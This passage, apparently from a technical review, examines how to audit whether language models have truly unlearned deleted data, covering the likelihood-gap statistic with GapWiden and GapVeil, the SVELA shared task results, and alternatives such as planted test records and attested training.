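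CNIL suggests that a developer may ask the person making the request for the prompts they believe reveal memorised data. It warns that a revealing answer may be a guess based on other data or come from a search tool attached to the model. An answer that reveals nothing also proves little, since the knowledge may still be in the weights.

### The likelihood gap as evidence of deletion

A developer has both the original and the unlearned model, and could use the difference between them as evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed a way to do this. For a question $x$ whose answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, they compute the average drop in log probability:

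$$G(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unl}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

*Auditability* is the AUROC of this gap, the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. Tiwary and colleagues also tried three other statistics and reported the best of the four for each method, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

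They tested eleven unlearning methods on auditability and three other measures. The forgetting score is the share of an answer's new content words, meaning those not already in the question, that the model fails to produce. Retention is the share it does produce on retained questions. For leakage, an outsider who sees only the model's answers looks for refusals, repetition and similar oddities, and tries to tell the forgotten authors from invented ones that were never in the data. A leakage score of 1 means the outsider does no better than chance, so high scores are good in every column. These are results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors:

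| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.745 | 0.278 | 0.960 | 0.623 |
| Gradient difference | 0.968 | 0.016 | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| NPO | 0.872 | 0.604 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SimNPO | 0.894 | 0.596 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.710 | 1.000 |
| RMU | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.476 | 0.999 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.904 | 0.631 | 0.753 | 0.944 |
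| Average with the paper's additions | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Tiwary and colleagues conclude that no existing method does well on all four.

High auditability shows that the model changed more on the answers it was meant to forget than on the retained ones, but not that it forgot them, because an AUROC depends on the order of the gaps, not their size. If every answer to be forgotten became 5% less likely per token and every retained one changed by less than 1%, the score would be a perfect 1. Similarly, after gradient ascent to forget 1% of the authors, the same Llama model had an auditability of 0.983 but still produced about 72% of the content words it was supposed to have forgotten.

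A perfect deletion could also fail the audit. If a deleted web page had barely influenced a large model, a clean model would assign its text almost the same probabilities as the original, and the AUROC would be close to 0.5. In Ginart and colleagues' clustering procedure, exact deletion can even leave the model unchanged. TOFU doesn't expose this problem because its original models are fine-tuned specifically on text about the authors to be forgotten.

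### When evidence for the auditor informs outsiders

Tiwary and colleagues point out that a change large enough to prove a deletion can also reveal it. RMU's leakage score of 0.476 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 for an outsider who sees only the model's answers. Such an outsider could learn that a person's data was in the training set and that the person wanted it removed. Someone with both the original and unlearned models could also reconstruct deleted text from the differences between them. An independent auditor checking the developer's figures needs access to both models, including the original, which still contains the data.

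The conflict is avoidable because the auditor compares two models, while the outsider sees only one. A clean TOFU model differs from the original in its answers about the forgotten authors, but it answers questions about them as it would about anyone else it hadn't learned about. In Tiwary and colleagues' tests, the outsider had no detectable advantage against clean models of any of the three sizes. Leakage arises when unlearning produces answers that a clean model wouldn't give, such as refusals or gibberish.

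Their solution has two parts. The first, GapWiden, fine-tunes the unlearned model further to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\max(0,\,m-G)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[s(g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the gap at a single token and $s$ is a smooth penalty that keeps it near zero on retained answers. With their setting of $m=6$, the loss pushes the average probability per token of a forgotten answer down by a factor of about 400. On TOFU, they used GapWiden only where auditability was below 0.95. It raised the score for gradient ascent in the table from 0.623 to 1.000.

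However, GapWiden trains on the audit statistic itself, so a high score afterwards shows little except that the training worked. A developer could make the audit's exact wording improbable but leave the facts available under other wordings, as in some models that Yang and Yeung tested. An auditor would have to choose the test questions independently and keep them secret.

GapWiden also makes leakage worse. Tiwary and colleagues measured the outsider's advantage as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, and for gradient ascent it rose from 0.10 to 0.30. They therefore add GapVeil, which controls what users see:

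1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the gap for this draft using both models, and shows the draft to the user if the gap is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise it bans the draft's content words and has the original model try again, up to three times.
4. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

The original model therefore generates every answer, and the unlearned model is used only to select which answers to block. This explains why average retention rose from 0.631 to 0.955, but the deployed system still contains everything the original learned from the deleted data. GapVeil is an output filter, which might satisfy CNIL where retraining is disproportionate, but its audit score applies to the unlearned model, not the one that generates the answers. Anyone who stole the system would get a model with the deleted data's full influence and a second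 model that helps to locate that influence. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that the method would pose severe privacy risks if a developer used it on a model with published weights.

The filter causes other problems. The original model correctly answered that Hina Ameen, one of the invented authors, teaches geology at the University of Karachi. With the filter, the system answered that she has no ties to any educational institution. A clean model might also guess wrongly, but this system rejects the correct answer and pushes the model towards a different one. For a real person, this could replace a privacy complaint with one about false information. On the news articles in MUSE, average retention fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because the retained texts share names and themes with the forgotten ones, so the filter blocked correct answers about both.

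The leakage scores after filtering are also too favourable. The formula counts any AUROC below 0.5 as no leakage, although an outsider could reverse the guesses and do better than chance. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for this in a separate analysis, the outsider's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.65. Filtering therefore greatly reduced leakage for the methods that had leaked most, but not for gradient ascent, where the advantage was 0.10 before filtering.

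### SVELA's test of outside verification

An auditor without the original model can't compute the gap. SVELA (Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers) tested how well outsiders do without that model. It was a shared task, a competition on common data, at the 2026 EVALITA campaign for Italian language technology. Savelli and colleagues invented 800 actors, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German, with 20 facts about each actor. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on most of the actors, then applied one of five unlearning methods to each model.

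Participants wrote programs to decide whether a model had retained, forgotten or never seen an actor. In a harder version, the programs had to decide this for each fact separately. The programs could use the model's weights and activations, and participants could train their classifiers on labelled examples. The organisers then ran the programs on both public and hidden models.

The score was macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a program's verdicts for a class that are right, and recall, the share of the class that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the three classes. About 64% of the items were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen. A program that guesses at random in these proportions has an F1 equal to each class's share, so its macro-F1 is 0.333. The last two rows of the table assume that the test data had the same proportions:

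| Program | Actors, 1B | Actors, 3B | Facts, 1B | Facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Random guessing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always answering "retained" | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

The winning team barely beat random guessing. The programs' F1 for the "retained" class was between about 0.64 and 0.78, but always answering "retained" gives 0.78 without looking at the model. These scores therefore don't support Savelli and colleagues' conclusion that retained information is comparatively easy to detect.

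Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, trained a classifier on activations from the last four layers, and its F1 for forgotten actors was below 0.10. They suggest that unlearning had made these actors look like ones the model had never seen. But for the smaller models, the classifier's "retained" predictions were right 64% of the time, which matches the share of retained actors. It hadn't learned to recognise retained knowledge either, so its failure on forgotten actors is weak evidence about unlearning.

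The programs also received the questions without the correct answers, whereas an auditor working with a person who asks for deletion could learn that person's address and check whether the model gives it. It would still be difficult to distinguish facts the model had forgotten from facts it had never seen, and after perfect unlearning it should be impossible. A low score could therefore mean good unlearning or a poor detector. The organisers could separate these explanations by including clean models, which take little compute to train at this size, and models that had not unlearned anything.

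Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, observe that real evaluators rarely have the training data, the unlearning procedure or a retrained model. Their method still needs the model's raw token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Substitutes for a clean model

**Held-out data from the same source** can serve as a baseline in place of a clean model. If a publisher kept some articles out of training at random, the deleted and held-out articles would have the same average familiarity score under a clean model. An auditor can check whether this is also true of the unlearned model, using that model alone. Random selection is essential because date and subject also affect familiarity. Cosma and Finke's $M_4$, which compares records within one model, has a similar weakness because its normal value depends on the data.

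Passing shows only that this test found no difference in average loss between the deleted and held-out articles. A dishonest developer could adjust the model so that its loss on the deleted articles is ordinary but paraphrases of their content are still easy to extract. A developer who knows which articles were held out could also hide the difference by training on them.

**Small-scale retraining** means training a small original model and a small clean one, applying the unlearning method to the original, and comparing the result with the clean model. This can certify that the method works on that model and data. Extending the conclusion to the large model assumes that the method works the same way there, which earlier results make doubtful. The outcome of unlearning can depend on the order of training, and Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more training to relearn a missing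 subject than smaller ones. A dishonest developer could also tune the method until the small model passes, then run a weaker version on the large one. For dangerous capabilities, a small clean model may still be the best reference available, because the other substitutes test particular records rather than an ability.

**Planted test records** provide an exact statistical test. Before training, an auditor invents a person, draws a phone number at random from a secret list of $N$ equally plausible numbers, and gets the record into the training data. After the developer claims to have deleted it, the auditor ranks all $N$ numbers by the probability the model gives them. If nothing of the record remains, the planted number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks $r$th or higher is

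$$p=\frac{r}{N}$$

If a planted number ranks first among 1,000 numbers, the p-value is 0.001. Reaching the same p-value with clean models would require 999 of them. An unusually low rank suggests that the developer pushed the number below where a clean model would put it. Tiwary and colleagues mention a related approach, WaterDrum, in which data owners plant watermarks in their text.

The auditor must first check that the original model had learned the number, because a model that never learned it would also pass. The auditor may need to repeat the record in the training data, since the Hubble models showed little sign of having seen a passage that appeared only once. But repetition makes planted records easier to spot. A dishonest developer who recognises them could leave them out of training or delete them with special care, without properly deleting anyone else's data. The test therefore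 certifies the deletion of real records only if the developer can't tell them from planted ones.

**Attested records of the training process** provide direct evidence of what the developer did. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data set before training, which makes later changes detectable, and then proves that a stated program produced the weights from that data. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle do this without revealing the data. Such a proof certifies exact unlearning with respect to the listed data if the program retrains without the deleted records, but if the program is NPO, it certifies only that the developer ran NPO.

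Ordinary training logs are weaker evidence. Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge them, although a strict verifier may catch known forgeries. Even a sound proof covers only the data the developer declared. A dishonest developer could keep a reworded copy of a deleted record elsewhere in the data set, or prove the deletion for one model and deploy another. An auditor would need to search the declared data for copies and confirm that the deployed weights match those covered by the proof.

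Privacy law can make attestation harder. CNIL says that a developer who can't identify the people in a data set need not keep the training data or identifying details just to answer their requests. A developer who deletes this material may be following the principle of collecting and keeping as little personal data as possible, but can no longer retrain without a particular person's records or show an auditor which records the data set contained.

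Planted records and attestation work better together. Suppose the developer has to publish the fingerprint of the data and attest to the deletion before learning which records were planted. An auditor can then detect whether the developer left the planted records out, and the developer would have to guess which records those are to delete them with special care.
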